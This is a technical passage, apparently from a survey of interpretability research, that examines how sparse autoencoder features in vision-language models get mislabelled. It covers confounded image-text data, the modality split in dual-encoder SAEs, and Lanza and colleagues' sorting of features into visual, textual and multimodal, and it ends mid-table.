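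Zhang and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they tried to measure steering on a larger scale. They steered 100 features for objects while asking "What do you see in this image?" about a plain white picture, and only 11 changed the answer. They note that such results depend heavily on the prompt. The other 89 may do nothing, or they may have effects that don't appear with this question and picture.

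Holding the text fixed is a valid way to measure the effect of the image, but it is a mistake to leave the text condition out of the feature's label. The label "fires on kayakers when the user asks about danger" would be accurate, and the next researcher would know from it what to vary.

### When the mask hides the cause

Blacking out the inactive patches can remove the reason a feature fired on the active ones. Through attention, a feature may fire on a person's hand because a capsized kayak is beside it. After masking, the explainer receives five pictures of hands and proposes the label "hands".

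That name would score well on IoU, because a segmentation model would outline the same hands. A photograph of a hand that doesn't activate the feature would expose the mistake, but a list of top examples can't contain one.

Lanza and colleagues argue that this method's masking removes too much context, and they give their explainer the question and answer along with the masked picture. They also find that black patches make similarity scores from the dual encoders CLIP and ALIGN less reliable, so they blur the inactive patches when scoring.

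A capable explainer might infer the missing context and, shown the tip of a paddle and a strip of water, could reasonably write "kayaking". That name would rest partly on the explainer's knowledge of where paddles usually appear, and the explainer would give the same name if the feature also fired on paddles hanging in a shop. Missing text is even harder to infer. A photograph of a kayaker could come with a question about danger, the price of kayaks or the colour of the life jacket, and the explainer can't tell which from the image alone.

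Giving the explainer the question removes the guesswork, but the explainer may then make the opposite mistake and write "danger" into the name of a feature that doesn't depend on the text. Lanza and colleagues try to prevent this by telling the explainer to consider the text only marginally and to base the concept mainly on visual patterns. But I expect that an explainer told to give the text little weight will also tend to leave it out of the name when it does matter.

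### When pictures and texts always match

Errors are hardest to notice when the image and the text vary together in the data. Suppose every photograph of a kayaker in a dataset comes with a question about danger, and no other photograph does. The researcher then observes only f00 and f11, so five kinds of feature give identical readings.

| Kind | Observed: neither (f00) | Observed: both (f11) | Never observed: image only (f10) | Never observed: text only (f01) |
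|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Textual | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Additive | 0 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Shared | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Both required | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The same problem appears if the researcher fits an equation to the data. As before, i and t are 1 or 0 for the kayak in the image and danger in the text:

activation = a + b·i + c·t + d·i·t

The coefficient b is the effect of the image alone, c is the effect of the text alone, and d is the interaction. In matching data, i, t and i·t are equal in every example, so the data determine only a, which is 0, and the sum b + c + d, which is 6. All five features fit these values. The visual feature has b = 6, the textual feature has c = 6, and the additive feature has b = c = 3. The shared feature has b = c = 6 and d = −6, while the feature that requires both has d = 6. More matching examples would make the estimate of the sum more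 precise but would not separate b, c and d.

Real datasets usually contain some mismatches, but a feature's top examples can easily miss them. Suppose that of 1,000 examples, 500 have both the kayak and the question about danger, 490 have neither, 5 have only the kayak and 5 have only the question. A visual feature for kayaks fires equally strongly on all 505 examples that contain one. If the top five are effectively a random draw from these, there is a 95 per cent chance that all five also have the question. In that case, the list would look the same as one for a feature that requires both.

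Collecting top texts as well as top images doesn't remove the problem. The top texts for the kayaking feature that Lanza and colleagues found all came with suitable photographs, and one refers to "the woman in the image", so these texts don't show whether the feature would fire on the same words without a photograph.

A model's design can sometimes fill in the missing cells. If the model uses causal attention and the image comes before the question, image positions receive no information from the question, so readings of 0 and 6 at an image position do identify an image effect. All five possibilities still remain at question and answer positions.

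### Misleading examples within a single modality

Top examples can mislead even when text is the only modality. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined neurons in the final layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. The sentences that most activated neuron 221 differed depending on where the text came from. In Quora questions, they were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking things out of briefcases and pockets.

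Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for patterns in each list of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were those that activated a neuron most or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the neurons' lists, compared with 14 per cent of the random lists. Across four datasets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns. Lists for randomly chosen directions in the activation space had patterns about as often as those for neurons, at 82 per cent. A clear theme among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents that theme.

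They trace the illusion partly to the datasets, which occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so each dataset's highest-scoring sentences come from a different region. Sentences with similar meanings also lie close together, so the few at the extreme end of any direction are likely to resemble one another. The annotators contributed too, since some found patterns far more readily than others.

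Relying on top examples and analysing only one modality are overlapping problems, but they need different remedies. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. If a feature was named from holiday photographs, testing it on street scenes or medical scans could well show that the name is wrong, but it would not show whether the feature also responds to text. Several datasets of matching pairs would not distinguish the five kinds in the table above either, because they would all lack the same two cells.

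Their results also cover only individual neurons and random directions. Researchers train SAEs to get features with a single meaning, so SAE features may suffer less from the illusion. But even a feature with one clear meaning can depend on text that the researcher didn't vary.

### Visual neurons whose responses change with sound

Neuroscientists have faced a similar labelling problem. They traditionally studied how the senses combine by looking for bimodal neurons, which respond to each of two senses separately. In *Multisensory Processing in "Unimodal" Neurons*, Allman and Meredith (2007) instead recorded every neuron they encountered in one visual area of the cat's cortex, and tested each with visual stimuli and sounds, separately and together. Of the neurons that responded to visual stimuli but not to sound alone, 16 per cent responded significantly more strongly when a sound accompanied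 the visual stimulus.

These neurons have a pattern like (0, 4, 0, 8) in the two-by-two table. An experimenter who tested vision alone and then sound alone would still mislabel them as visual, because only the combined test reveals the effect. Since sound alone does nothing, the interaction is f11 − f10, and any chance increase in this difference looks like amplification. The experimenter therefore has to repeat the trials and check that the difference is statistically reliable.

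A second modality can also reduce a neuron's response. *Subpopulations of neurons in the perirhinal cortex* describes visual cells that fired less when a sound accompanied the same picture. *Visual influences on ferret auditory cortex* (Bizley and King, 2009) reports that visual input often modulates a neuron's response to sound without itself making the neuron fire. About 15 to 20 per cent of neurons in the primary auditory areas were visually sensitive, compared with around 50 per cent or more in higher areas.

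These studies bear on the objection that features depending on both inputs may be too rare to worry about. *Not just for bimodal neurons anymore* (Allman, Keniston and Meredith, 2009), a later study of the same area of the cat's cortex, found that non-bimodal neurons produced more than twice as much of the area's multisensory signal as bimodal ones, so selecting the obviously bimodal neurons first would have missed most of the signal. Some of the individual effects were so small that they showed up only across the population.

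The proportion of such neurons can vary greatly even between similar areas. In *Audiovisual integration in macaque face patch neurons*, Khandhadia, Murphy and colleagues (2021) compared two of the areas in the macaque brain that respond strongly to faces. They played 15 clips of monkeys calling, each with picture and sound, picture alone and sound alone. Across all the clips, sound influenced 76 per cent of 119 neurons in one area and none of 55 in the other. In the first area, picture and sound interacted significantly in 58 per cent of the neurons, most often because sound changed the response to the picture, and had roughly additive effects in 14 per cent.

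The choice of stimulus also mattered. A single clip revealed an effect of sound in only 24 to 51 per cent of the neurons in that first area. In a second experiment with an animated monkey face, sound affected 26 of 99 neurons. When Khandhadia and colleagues replaced the face with a disk that moved in time with the call, the number fell to 5. An experiment with only the disk would have suggested that sound had little effect there.

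None of these percentages carries over to VLMs, because they count neurons rather than SAE features and involve sound rather than text. The brain also has connections in both directions, whereas in a causal model, a question placed after the image cannot change the activations at the image positions. The precedent does show that this mistake happens in practice, and that a count from one brain area or set of stimuli poorly predicts the count from another.

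If features that depend on both inputs are rare in VLMs, most "visual" labels will be correct. Suppose that of 1,000 features that fire on pictures, 900 are visual, 80 are shared and 20 depend on the combination. Calling them all visual would be right 90 per cent of the time, but it would mislabel all 20 of the features needed to explain how a model recognises a dangerous question about a harmless photograph. A survey that uses only pictures can't establish that features that depend on both inputs are rare, because it would count each of them as visual or as having no concept.

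## Why shared concepts can appear as separate image and text features

An analysis that includes both images and text can still give misleading labels. When researchers train one SAE on a dual encoder's embeddings of both photographs and captions, most of its features fire on only one modality, so a concept such as "zebra" gets separate image and text features instead of a shared one. This result, called the modality split, is surprising because the dual encoder is trained to give a photograph and its caption similar embeddings.

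Researchers disagree about the cause. The model may represent a zebra in a photograph differently from a zebra in a sentence, in which case the separate SAE features reflect a real difference in the model. Or the model may represent both in the same way, and the SAE may split one concept in two because of how it selects features or what its training rewards.

### How complete the split is

Papadimitriou and colleagues trained SAEs on 600,000 embeddings from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. They used three dual encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2) and AIMv2, which they describe as autoregressive. For each feature they computed

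modality score = E_image(z) / (E_image(z) + E_text(z))

where E_image(z) is the feature's average strength over all the images and E_text(z) is its average over all the texts. A feature that fires only on images scores 1, and one that fires only on text scores 0. A feature that averages 0.03 on images and 0.01 on texts scores 0.75.

In all four models, the scores clustered at 0 and 1, with a smaller number around one half. Weighting each feature by its energy (here, its average strength across the dataset) made the pattern much stronger. Almost all the energy belonged to features that were nearly exclusive to one modality.

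The split recurs across training runs because the most used features, which carry nearly all the energy, barely change with the random seed. Papadimitriou and colleagues also trained SAEs on seven mixtures of data, from five images per text to five texts per image. The mixture changed how many image and text features the SAE learned, but the features with the most energy stayed largely the same. These checks show that SAEs reliably produce the split, but not that the model has it, because every SAE in the comparison had the same design and could have had the same bias.

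### How a cutoff can divide one direction

If the split came entirely from the model, each feature's direction should point towards the region of its own modality. Papadimitriou and colleagues tested this by projecting the embeddings onto each direction and measuring how well the result separated images from texts. Many high-energy features separated them almost perfectly. But a substantial number, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, did little better than chance, even though most features fired almost exclusively on one modality.

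They attribute this to the step that makes the features sparse. Their SAEs use BatchTopK, which keeps the highest raw scores across a batch of inputs and sets the rest to zero. All the images and texts in a batch therefore share one cutoff, so a small difference in raw scores can determine which modality activates the feature.

Suppose a batch contains 1,000 photographs and 1,000 captions, and ten of each are about zebras. The zebra feature has a raw score of 0.30 for the zebra photographs and 0.26 for the zebra captions. Its scores for everything else are close to zero and do not differ between images and texts.

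| Cutoff | Strength on zebra photographs | Strength on zebra captions | Modality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 0.30 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

The feature looks visual with the higher cutoff and shared with the lower one, although the model's embeddings are identical in both cases. The direction is almost useless for classifying modality. At best, a classifier using it would identify the ten zebra photographs as images and guess on the rest, getting 1,010 out of 2,000 correct, or 50.5 per cent.

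The encoder may add to the effect. Its weights are separate from the decoder direction used in the classifier test, so it could give images a higher raw score even when the decoder direction is neutral. Comparing the raw scores of matching photographs and captions before the cutoff would show how many features are split in this way. The explanation doesn't cover the high-energy features whose directions separate images from texts almost perfectly.

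### Bridges between separate features

A split dictionary can still describe how the model matches photographs with captions, because two features that never fire on the same input may point in similar directions. The bridge score of Papadimitriou and colleagues measures this for an image feature i and a text feature j:

bridge score = E[zᵢ(image) × zⱼ(caption)] × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

The bridge score is the average product of the two features' strengths over matching pairs, multiplied by the cosine between their directions. Suppose a feature for surfboards in photographs and a feature for surfboards in captions both fire with a strength of 0.5 in one pair out of ten. The average product is 0.025. If the directions have a cosine of 0.4, the bridge score is 0.01.

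The bridge scores of all feature pairs add up to the average similarity between a photograph and its own caption, apart from offsets and reconstruction error. The scores therefore indicate which features the match comes from. However, features that fire on every input can have high bridge scores without helping the model choose between captions, because the score doesn't correct for them.

### The case against reconstruction training

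Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that shared concepts split into separate image and text features partly because of how SAEs are trained. The usual reconstruction loss does not reward using the same feature in both modalities.

They call a dictionary split if an image and a text never share an active feature, and they first prove that an alternative to such a dictionary exists. Suppose a split dictionary has p features and exactly reconstructs n matching pairs, using at most K features per embedding and no negative strengths. If the embeddings in each pair have a positive dot product, then another dictionary with p + n features reconstructs all the embeddings with at most K + 1 features each, and the two lists of strengths for each pair have a positive dot product.

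Adding n features is a lot, because n is the number of pairs, not the number of concepts. Kaushik and colleagues trained SAEs with 8,192 features on CC3M, which contains about three million captioned pictures. For that dataset, the theorem guarantees a dictionary with about three million extra features. It doesn't show that a dictionary of ordinary size could do the same, or that the added features would mean anything. The theorem would also apply to photographs with the wrong captions, as long as the image and caption embeddings in each pair had a positive dot product.

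The experiments are more informative. Kaushik and colleagues added a group-sparse loss to the reconstruction loss. For a matching photograph and caption with strengths zᵢ and wᵢ on feature i, it is

Σᵢ √(zᵢ² + wᵢ²)

If the photograph activates one zebra feature with a strength of 1 and the caption activates another with a strength of 1, the loss is 1 + 1 = 2. If both activate the same feature, it is √2, or about 1.41, so sharing gives a lower loss. The full version of the method also disables a random set of features during training, the same set for the photograph and its caption, so both must use the remaining ones. The image and text embeddings share the encoder and decoder matrices, but each modality has its own offset, which can account for some of the modality gap.

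They tested how much of the match between modalities remained by classifying inputs using only the feature strengths. Each picture received the class name whose feature strengths were most similar to its own. If the dictionary were completely split, every similarity would be zero and the method would fail. They ran the same test on CLAP, a dual encoder for audio and text.

| Accuracy, per cent | Ordinary SAE | Group-sparse | Group-sparse, masked | Original embeddings |
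|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (pictures) | 65.7 | 80.8 | 84.2 | 91.6 |
| CIFAR-100 (pictures) | 41.8 | 52.6 | 55.4 | 68.7 |
| ImageNet (pictures) | 30.3 | 35.4 | 37.3 | 68.6 |
| GTZAN (music genres) | 37.6 | 70.5 | 67.2 | 71.0 |
| NSynth (instruments) | 26.5 | 30.3 | 35.4 | 33.9 |

The ordinary SAE classified 65.7 per cent of the CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing, so its dictionary was only partly split. The new loss improved every result, which is good evidence that the training objective affects how much the dictionary splits. On ImageNet, though, even the best SAE retained little more than half of the original accuracy.

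The split can also produce bad names. Kaushik and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise blonde hair from CLIP embeddings, then named the features that contributed most to it. Each name was the word or phrase whose CLIP embedding was closest to the feature's direction. The names included "cactus" and "heron" with the ordinary SAE, and "blond girl" and "blonde woman" with the masked group-sparse SAE. The closest word to an image feature may describe it poorly if the matching text feature has a different direction in the SAE.

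### The assumption of equal energy

Dhimoïla and colleagues also attribute the split to the SAE, but for a slightly different reason. Many dictionaries can reconstruct the same embeddings about equally well, so the reconstruction loss can't determine which one reflects the model's concepts. They propose choosing among them by assuming that a concept shared by images and text has the same energy in both. Their energy measure squares activation strengths, so it gives more weight to strong activations than the average that Papadimitriou and colleagues use.

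The assumption is plausible for the subject of a picture, which the caption usually mentions, but less so for the background. A photograph of a zebra nearly always shows some ground, which few captions mention, so a feature for grass could be shared and still have more energy in images than in text.

During training, Dhimoïla and colleagues reward the SAE for giving a photograph and its caption similar feature strengths, with a small weight of about 0.0001. This discourages features that fire on photographs and captions that don't match, even if those features have equal energy in both modalities.

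They tested the method on artificial data with known concepts and measured matching accuracy, which is how well the learned features fire when the true concepts are present. When each shared concept had the same direction in both modalities, the ordinary SAE scored 0.29 and the aligned one 0.52. When the directions differed, both scored about 0.82, so the reward didn't lower accuracy even when its assumption of a shared direction was false.

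They then trained both kinds of SAE on one million embeddings from each of six dual encoders. The table gives the ordinary SAE first and the aligned one second. The alignment ratio compares two parts of the match between photographs and captions: the part from features that fire in both modalities, divided by the part from single-modality features. The last column shows how much recall, a measure of retrieval, fell after they removed the single-modality features.

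| Model | Reconstruction error | Alignment ratio | Fall in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.141, 0.163 | 0.33, 4.23 | 0.224, 0.125 |
| CLIP-L | 0.207, 0.213 | 1.57, 4.09 | 0.039, 0.021 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.246, 0.257 | 4.07, 16.02 | 0.037, 0.018 |
| OpenCLIP-L | 0.244, 0.253 | 8.74, 16.58 | 0.001, 0.000 |
| SigLIP | 0.212, 0.214 | 1.37, 2.18 | 0.023, 0.006 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.115, 0.115 | 0.71, 1.48 | 0.007, −0.006 |

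For five of the six models, the last column supports their conclusion that features firing in both modalities account for the whole match, since removing all other features lowered recall by at most 0.021. Recall fell much more for CLIP. The ratios are also weaker evidence than the conclusion suggests, since SigLIP2's ratio of 1.48 means that about 40 per cent of the match still came from single-modality features. Sharing also raised CLIP's reconstruction error by 16 per cent.

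In the aligned SAEs, most features fired in both modalities with moderate energy, while a few single-modality features had very high energy. This can partly be reconciled with the results of Papadimitriou and colleagues, because a few very energetic features can dominate an energy-weighted total even if most features are shared. The two groups still disagree about how many features are shared and what links a photograph to its caption, but they used different SAEs. Dhimoïla and colleagues built theirs on matching pursuit, which tends to produce more shared features.

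Separating the two kinds of feature also has a practical use. Suppose a user searches for a sapphire by adding the embedding of the text "is not red but blue" to the embedding of a ruby picture. The text embedding contains features that never occur in images, so the sum doesn't resemble the embedding of any real picture. Dhimoïla and colleagues added only the text's shared features, and the resulting embeddings were closer to those of real images in all six models.

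### The same concept in two directions

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, argue instead that the model itself often represents a concept differently in images and text, and that an SAE with two features for that concept accurately reflects the model.

To measure this, they trained one SAE on image embeddings and another on text embeddings, using COCO and four dual encoders. They looked for an image feature and a text feature that tended to fire on the same photograph-caption pairs, and compared the two directions. For baseball, the strengths of the two features had a correlation of 0.67, but the cosine distance between their directions (one minus the cosine) was 0.42. For policemen, the distance was 0.50. More strongly correlated features tended to be closer together, but even those with correlations above 0.8 were generally some distance apart. Larger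 versions of the four models showed the same pattern.

When a concept has different directions in image and text, a single shared feature can't reconstruct both exactly. For baseball, the best shared direction is halfway between the image and text directions. If ρ is the cosine between them, the shared direction misses a fraction (1 − ρ)/2 of the squared length of each, which is 21 per cent for baseball. Two separate features can capture both directions in full. Lee and colleagues prove that, when concepts are rare enough and the SAE has room for all the directions, minimising the reconstruction loss leads to separate features. If the SAE has too little room, it merges directions that are close together, which may belong to different concepts.

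They also calculate when an extra loss would force a merger. In the simplest case, a single concept that always has a strength of 1, the group-sparse loss merges the two baseball features once its weight exceeds about 0.57. Above about 1.26, it is cheaper for the SAE to switch both features off. The method of Dhimoïla and colleagues merges them at a weight above

2(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

which is about 0.53. The weight that Dhimoïla and colleagues used was thousands of times smaller. The two papers scale their losses differently, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but the calculation fits the artificial data, where a small weight did not force different directions together.

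Lee and colleagues therefore train the two SAEs separately and match their features afterwards. They compute the correlation between every image feature and every text feature over the training pairs, find the one-to-one matching with the highest total correlation, and renumber the text features so that matched features have the same number. Renumbering doesn't change the features' directions, so it doesn't affect reconstruction.

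The comparison used CLIP. Each method had the same total number of SAE parameters and was trained on CC3M. Retrieval is the percentage of COCO searches in which the correct item came first.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Image-to-text retrieval | Text-to-image retrieval | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE for both | 0.090 | 6.1 | 3.4 | 15.7 |
| With the equal-energy method | 0.091 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 13.0 |
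| With the group-sparse loss | 0.105 | 7.1 | 4.3 | 26.6 |
| Separate SAEs, unmatched | 0.089 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Separate SAEs, matched | 0.089 | 16.0 | 11.4 | 25.1 |

The matched SAEs had the lowest reconstruction error and more than double the retrieval scores of the next best method. They also did best when the researchers searched for pictures of a chosen object by adding a feature's direction to an image embedding. Training with the group-sparse loss raised reconstruction error by about 17 per cent but made ImageNet classification slightly more accurate. It improved retrieval only slightly over the plain shared SAE.

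The equal-energy method changed little in this comparison, as one would expect if its weight was too small to merge features. However, Lee and colleagues added it to a TopK SAE, while Dhimoïla and colleagues designed it for a matching-pursuit SAE, so the table doesn't refute the original results.

High retrieval scores also don't prove that the two features in each matched pair mean the same thing. An image feature for kayaks and a text feature for rivers would often fire on the same image-caption pairs, so matching them would help retrieval. The procedure gives each feature at most one partner, although Papadimitriou and colleagues found that one visual feature, such as one for surfboards, can correspond to a group of related text features. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that correlation may be a less accurate guide when captions only loosely describe their images.

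### Where the explanations conflict

All four papers accept that an ordinary SAE tends to produce separate image and text features for a shared concept, but they differ on why and on what links the two modalities.

| Work | Main cause of the split | What links a photograph to its caption |
|---|---|---|
| Papadimitriou and colleagues | The cutoff favours one modality, even for some nearly neutral directions | Bridges between single-modality features |
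| Kaushik and colleagues | The reconstruction loss doesn't reward sharing | Features that a suitable loss can make active in both |
| Dhimoïla and colleagues | Ordinary training doesn't select the dictionary with equal energies | Features that fire in both modalities |
| Lee and colleagues | The model uses different directions for the same concept | Pairs of features that fire on matching inputs |

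Part of the conflict is about how to describe the same geometry. Let φ be the image direction for baseball and ψ the text direction. Both can be written with a midpoint m and a difference h:

φ = m + h and ψ = m − h, where m = (φ + ψ)/2 and h = (φ − ψ)/2

An SAE can represent baseball in a photograph exactly, either with the single feature φ or with a shared feature for m plus an image-only feature for h. At a cosine of 0.58, the shared part m accounts for 79 per cent of the squared length and the difference h for the other 21 per cent.

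The simpler description depends on whether h is the same for every concept. If it is, one image-only feature and one text-only feature can supply the difference for all concepts, and every other feature can be shared. This would look much like the result of Dhimoïla and colleagues, with a few high-energy single-modality features and many shared ones. If h varies, sharing requires extra features for each concept, and the separate dictionaries of Lee and colleagues are the more natural description.

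A researcher could test this by computing h for several hundred strongly correlated pairs and checking whether the results are parallel. Some indirect evidence suggests they are not. Dhimoïla and colleagues report that moving the image and text embeddings to a common centre still leaves them clearly separated, so one constant difference doesn't explain the whole gap. Lee and colleagues also found large distances between directions, even though their SAEs have offsets that can absorb such a constant.

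The distances need a control, because even two SAEs trained on the same images would not find identical directions. When Papadimitriou and colleagues changed only the random seed, the 512 most used features had a similarity of 0.92, a distance of 0.08. The average similarity over the whole dictionary was only 0.16, a distance of 0.84. A distance of 0.42 between image and text directions is therefore strong evidence of a real difference if SAEs find the feature reliably, but weak evidence if the feature is rare. Training two SAEs on images alone, with different seeds, and matching their features in the same way would show how much of the distance comes from the SAEs.

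Lee and colleagues also offer a proof that a modality gap implies at least one concept has different directions in images and text. The proof assumes that a photograph and its caption contain exactly the same concepts at the same strengths, so that only the directions can differ. Real captions leave things out, so a photograph of a zebra on grass would have a different embedding from its caption "a zebra" even if every shared concept had the same direction in both.

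The split probably has more than one cause. The group-sparse results show that the training objective matters, and the baseball example suggests that the model contributes too. Whatever the cause, a feature that fires only on photographs may have a counterpart among the text features, so it is worth looking for one before labelling the concept visual.

### Structured SAEs in a generative VLM

These four papers focus on embeddings that summarize a whole image or text. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, from July 2026, instead studies Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a generative VLM, and applies one SAE to both its image patches and text tokens. It attributes some of the disagreement between a feature's image and text meanings to poor image features. For example, a feature for park benches may also fire on the grass around them. An explainer might then summarize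 the images as "park scenery" and the texts as "bench", so the feature would look inconsistent even if the only text it fired on was about benches.

The method divides each image into regions by grouping patches that attend to one another and lie close together. It then adds two penalties to the SAE's training, neither of which involves the text. One discourages a feature from firing in several regions, and the other encourages the patches within a region to use the same small set of features.

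*When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* reports that the overlap between features and regions at layer 15 rose from 0.516 to 0.594, while the SAE still explained over 99 per cent of the variation in the activations. This improvement is partly expected, because the test measures overlap with the kind of region that the training penalties use. Consistency between the image and text summaries also rose, by 3.08 per cent on average, although the training never compared the two. Cleaner image features therefore seem to remove a small part of the mismatch. However, language models wrote and compared the summaries, so a gain of this size could also depend on how well they describe a tidier set of patches.

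A modality score can also miss different things in a generative VLM than in a dual encoder. In a dual encoder, neither network receives the other's input, so every feature is visual, textual or shared. A score near one half rules out a feature that is only visual or only textual, although the feature might still have two unrelated meanings.

In a generative VLM, a modality score near one half is no evidence that a feature needs both inputs, because a shared feature could have the same score. A feature that does need both can have an extreme score. For example, if a feature fires on the word "dangerous" in a question only when the picture shows a kayaker, all its activity is at text positions. A modality score that compares image positions with text positions would then be 0, as it would for a purely textual feature.

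## A study that sorts features into visual, textual and multimodal

Naming a feature from images alone does not show whether text affects it. To find out, Lanza and colleagues described each feature twice, once from the images that activate it most and once from the texts that do, and compared the two descriptions. They presented the work at the International Conference on Artificial Neural Networks in 2026. To their knowledge, it was the first systematic study of multimodal concepts using SAEs.

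### From activations to a label

The study uses LLaVA-NeXT-8B and the SAE that Zhang and colleagues trained at layer 24, which has 131,072 features. (Zhang and colleagues call it the 25th layer, probably because they count from one.) Lanza and colleagues studied the first 5,000 features, just under 4 per cent of the total. They used the first 15 per cent of the LLaVA-NeXT dataset, in which each sample has an image, a question about it and an answer. One complete run took about 30 hours on two H100 processors.

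The procedure has five steps:

1. Run every sample through the model and the SAE, and record each feature's strength at the 576 image patches and at each token of the question and answer.
2. Average the strengths over the patches and, separately, over the text tokens. Keep the five samples with the highest image average and the five with the highest text average.
3. Query the explainer, LLaVA-72B, twice. The first query contains the five images with their inactive patches blacked out, plus the questions and answers. The second contains the five texts with the active tokens in brackets, plus the complete images. Each query returns a short description or a statement that there is no concept.
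4. If both queries return a description, compute the cosine similarity between the two descriptions with CLIP's text network, and again with that of ALIGN, another dual encoder. If both similarities exceed 0.8, label the feature multimodal.
5. If either similarity is lower, give the feature the modality whose description fits its own samples better.

A feature with only one description gets the modality of that description.

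The averaging in step 2 favours short texts. If a feature fires at 10 on one token of a ten-token text, it averages 1.0, but if it fires at 10 on five tokens of a hundred-token text, it averages 0.5. The longer text would rank lower, even though it might be more informative about the feature.

### Most labels never reached the similarity rule

The image-only baseline in the next table is the method of Zhang and colleagues. The last row is the remainder of the 5,000 features.

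| Label | Image-only baseline | Lanza and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Textual | not tested | 2,291 |
| Visual | 1,391 | 470 |
| Multimodal | not tested | 132 |
| No label | 3,609 | 2,107 |

Only 249 features had two descriptions, so the similarity rule played no part in labelling the other 2,644, or 91 per cent of the labelled features. Those features count as "visual" or "textual" because the explainer described one set of samples and not the other. The feature may never fire in the other modality, but it may also fire there on a mixture of things, or the explainer may have missed the theme. A feature that fired on kayaks in photographs and on unrelated words in text would count as visual.

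The features without a label are not necessarily inactive either. Zhang and colleagues warn that their set of images was too small to rule out such mistakes, and that they may have counted some working features as inactive. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) also offers some evidence from single neurons in LLaVA 1.5. Removing 14.6 per cent of the model's neurons, chosen because they responded only weakly to both images and text, lowered its accuracy on questions about pictures from 65.6 to 58.9 per cent. Removing the same number at random lowered it to 54.3 per cent.

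Of the 249 features with two descriptions, 132 passed the similarity test. Lanza and colleagues assigned the remaining 117 to the modality whose description fitted better, a step that may be biased towards text. CLIP scores a visual description by comparing the phrase with an image, and a textual description by comparing the phrase with a text. Because of the modality gap, similarities tend to be higher within a modality than across modalities. For example, the picture-based names of Zhang and colleagues had an average cosine of only about 0.24 with their images, while more than half of the 249 pairs of descriptions had a cosine above 0.8 with each other. If Lanza and colleagues compared raw scores, the textual description would nearly always score higher. Comparing ranks would avoid most of the problem, but they mention only the "higher" alignment score, which could mean either method. At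 worst, the bias could have moved 117 features from visual to textual, which is about 5% of 2,291 and 25% of 470.

### Fewer visual descriptions, and better ones

The number of visual features fell from 1,391 to 470 mostly because the new method produced fewer visual descriptions, not because it corrected wrong labels. The baseline produced visual descriptions for 1,391 features. The new method produced them for at most 719: the 470 visual features, the 132 multimodal ones and at most 117 of the textual ones. This drop therefore accounts for at least 672 of the 921 lost labels, and the comparison of images with text can account for at most 249.

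Lanza and colleagues argue that the remaining descriptions represent the images better. To test this, they took the five images behind each description, blurred the inactive patches, and had CLIP and ALIGN rank all the descriptions by how well they matched the images. The table shows how often the right description ranked among the top few.

| Ranked by, and method | Top 1 | Top 2 | Top 3 | Top 4 | Top 5 | Average |
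|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, baseline | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.246 |
| CLIP, new | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.658 |
| ALIGN, baseline | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.220 |
| ALIGN, new | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.670 |

The paper's headline improvement of "up to 45%" is the difference in percentage points between the last two averages. In relative terms, the ALIGN average tripled.

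If the baseline's shares apply to its 1,391 descriptions and the new method's to the 602 features labelled visual or multimodal, the number of descriptions that CLIP ranked first rose from about 210 to 270, and the number in the top five rose from about 430 to 480. The number outside the top five fell from about 960 to 130. By these estimates, the new method found slightly more good descriptions and discarded most of the bad ones. That makes its descriptions easier to trust, but it doesn't mean the method described the same features three times as well.

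Two details of the test also favour the new method. First, if each description was ranked only against others from the same method, the right one had about 1,390 alternatives for the baseline and perhaps 600 or 700 for the new method. Second, blurring leaves the rough shape of the scene visible. The baseline's explainer was given only the paddles, but the new explainer had the question and answer, so it could write "kayaking on a river" for a feature that fires only on paddles, and the blurred river would raise the score. An additional run with the same instructions but no question or answer would show how much of the gain came from the text.

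A second test, adopted from Zhang and colleagues, found almost no difference. An external model assigned each visual description to one of six categories (scene, object, part, material, texture or colour), and CLIP and ALIGN scored how well the category's name matched the images. With CLIP, the reported average rose from 20.84 to 21.98, but the six scores printed for the new method average 21.15, so the gain may be only 0.3 points. Scenes improved from 18.84 to 26.58 and textures from 4.69 to 9.61, while colours fell from 32.27 to 25.76. The explainer receives text about the whole picture, which may be why it did better on scenes and worse on colours.

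The ALIGN half of this test is uninformative. All twelve of its category scores lie between 16.57 and 16.94. An even split across the six categories would give 16.67 each, so ALIGN hardly distinguished the right category from the others for either method.

Lanza and colleagues evaluated the textual descriptions with the detection and fuzzing scores described in the first section. They used a language model without vision, Llama 3.1 70B, as the judge to check that the images in the query had not distorted the descriptions. The descriptions scored 0.78 and 0.80, compared with 0.76 and 0.74 for SAEs on Gemma 2 9B and 0.81 and 0.83 for SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B, both text-only models. Adding images to the query therefore did no obvious damage. However, the texts in this dataset are about the pictures, so a description that the explainer took from a picture would often fit the text too.

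### What a similarity of 0.8 means

The number of multimodal features depends heavily on where the threshold lies.

| Threshold | Multimodal features | Share of the 249 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 223 | 90 per cent |
| 0.8 | 132 | 53 per cent |
| 0.9 | 23 | 9 per cent |

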